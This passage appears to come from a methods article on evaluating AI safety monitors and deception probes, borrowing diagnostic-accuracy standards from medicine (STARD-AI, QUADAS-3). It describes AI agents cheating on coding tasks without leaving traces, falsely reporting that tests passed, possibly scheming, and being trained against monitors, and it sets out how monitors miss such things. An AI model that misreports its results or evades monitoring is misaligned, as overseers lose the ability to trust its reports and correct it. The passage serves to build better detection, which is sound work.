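The protocol labels cheating as honest work if it leaves no trace in the code, tests or logs, so a monitor that detects such cheating in the reasoning will be scored as raising a false alarm. The second verdict in step 5 shows roughly how often this might happen, but that verdict depends on the text that the monitor reads. The protocol also doesn't establish intent. A program that handles one input separately might be a cheat or a clumsy fix. The results apply to the agent as tested, so developers need a new audit if they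 later train it against the monitor. Jiang and colleagues found that their monitor stayed accurate under such training, but it reads activations, so a chain-of-thought monitor may fare differently.

### A protocol for a deception probe

Nobody has reliable labels for strategic deception yet, so this protocol covers only an agent's false reports about results it has just seen.

1. Call the target "misreporting". An agent that says all tests passed, just after the log showed a failure, has misreported whatever its motive.
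2. Give the agent tasks that tempt it to misreport, some of which go well and some badly. Keep the instructions the same, so that the prompt doesn't give away which reports are false.
3. Label each report by comparing it with the log. Neither the agent's reasoning nor the probe's score should play any part.
4. Check whether the agent had understood the log. Make a copy of the conversation from just before the report, and ask the copy a neutral question about the result. If it answers wrongly, put the case in a separate "possible mistake" group instead of deleting it.
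5. Compare reports that make the same claim. "All tests passed" should get a high score when it is false and a low one when it is true.
6. Train and test the probe on different kinds of task. Fix the threshold in advance, using truthful responses from neither set.
7. Train a text classifier that sees the report but not the log. If it does much better than chance, the wording gives away the answer. Also compare the probe with a language model that reads everything, to see whether the activations add anything.
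8. Recheck labels on a random sample of reports. Don't recheck only those on which the probe disagrees.

Step 6 is there because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results tend to overestimate accuracy, especially in small studies. Probes for rare deception also need very low false-alarm rates, which are hard to measure. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 truthful reports, its real false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a million truthful reports a month, that would mean about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms.

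A good result would not show that the probe detects scheming, or lies that logs can't disprove, such as denying a hidden goal. Step 4 isn't conclusive either, because the copy's answer is another statement by the same model and might be false. Even within the narrow target, the agent may misreport for a reason that rarely arises outside the test.

### What a flawed study can still show

Few published studies meet these standards, but many are still informative. As Kohn and colleagues argued about the shunt scans, when a study's flaws should have made a test look better than it is, a poor result is still evidence against the test.

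They also describe a study of 131 patients whose lung scans for blood clots were normal or nearly so. Only 55 of them had an angiogram, a more reliable test, which found clots in 5. Doctors followed the other 76 instead, and none developed a clot. The researchers reported that 126 of the 131, or 96%, had no clot, but called this an upper bound because angiograms might have found clots in some of the 76. A team that reads some unflagged transcripts and waits for incidents in the rest can report an upper bound in the same way.

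The table applies this reasoning to monitors. Each row assumes that the study has no other serious fault.

| Fault in the study | Informative result | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers saw the flags | Low sensitivity | The true value is probably lower still |
| Reviewers read a larger share of flagged than unflagged outputs, and nobody reweighted | Low sensitivity or high specificity | True sensitivity is lower and true specificity is higher |
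| Reviewers read only flagged outputs | Any predictive value | The value holds for those flags, but sensitivity remains unknown |
| Reviewers made mistakes unrelated to the monitor's | High sensitivity | The true value is at least as high |
| Only later incidents could reveal misses | Many misses | The monitor missed at least that many |
| Test cases were easier than real ones, or left out unclear ones | Low accuracy | The monitor will do no better in use |

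The assumption that there is no other serious fault is strong. The earlier reviewer who copied 10% of the monitor's verdicts also raised false alarms, which made the monitor's sensitivity look too low. The first row would mislead a reader in that case. When two faults bias an estimate in opposite directions, the reader needs some idea of how large each one is.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can reason like this only if researchers say how they made the labels. Medicine has separate tools for authors and for readers. STARD lists what authors should report, and Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items for medical AI. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should say who annotated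 the data, what experience they had, and whether they did it during ordinary care or afterwards.

QUADAS helps readers judge the risk of bias in a published study. The current version, QUADAS-3, was released in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now rate each estimate separately rather than the study as a whole, and they compare the study with an ideal trial. Separate ratings suit monitors because a study that reviews only the cases a monitor flagged may give a sound estimate of predictive value but a worthless estimate of sensitivity.

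These questions adapt both tools to AI monitors:

- What counts as a fault, and do the labels record attempts, successes or harm?
- Who or what made the labels? For people, give their number and training. For a model, give its version and full instructions.
- What did they see? List the monitor's verdict, the signal it reads and any outside evidence separately. Cohen and colleagues stress that STARD asks about blinding so that readers can interpret the results, whether or not blinding was desirable.
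- Which outputs got a label, and what was each one's chance of selection? Give the numbers at every stage, from all traffic down to the final table.
- How did the team settle disagreements and unclear cases? Show the results with unclear cases counted both ways.
- When did the team choose the monitor's threshold, and on which data?
- What does the full two-by-two table look like for each label source, with natural and constructed cases apart?
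- For each estimate, which faults remain, and in which direction do they probably push it?
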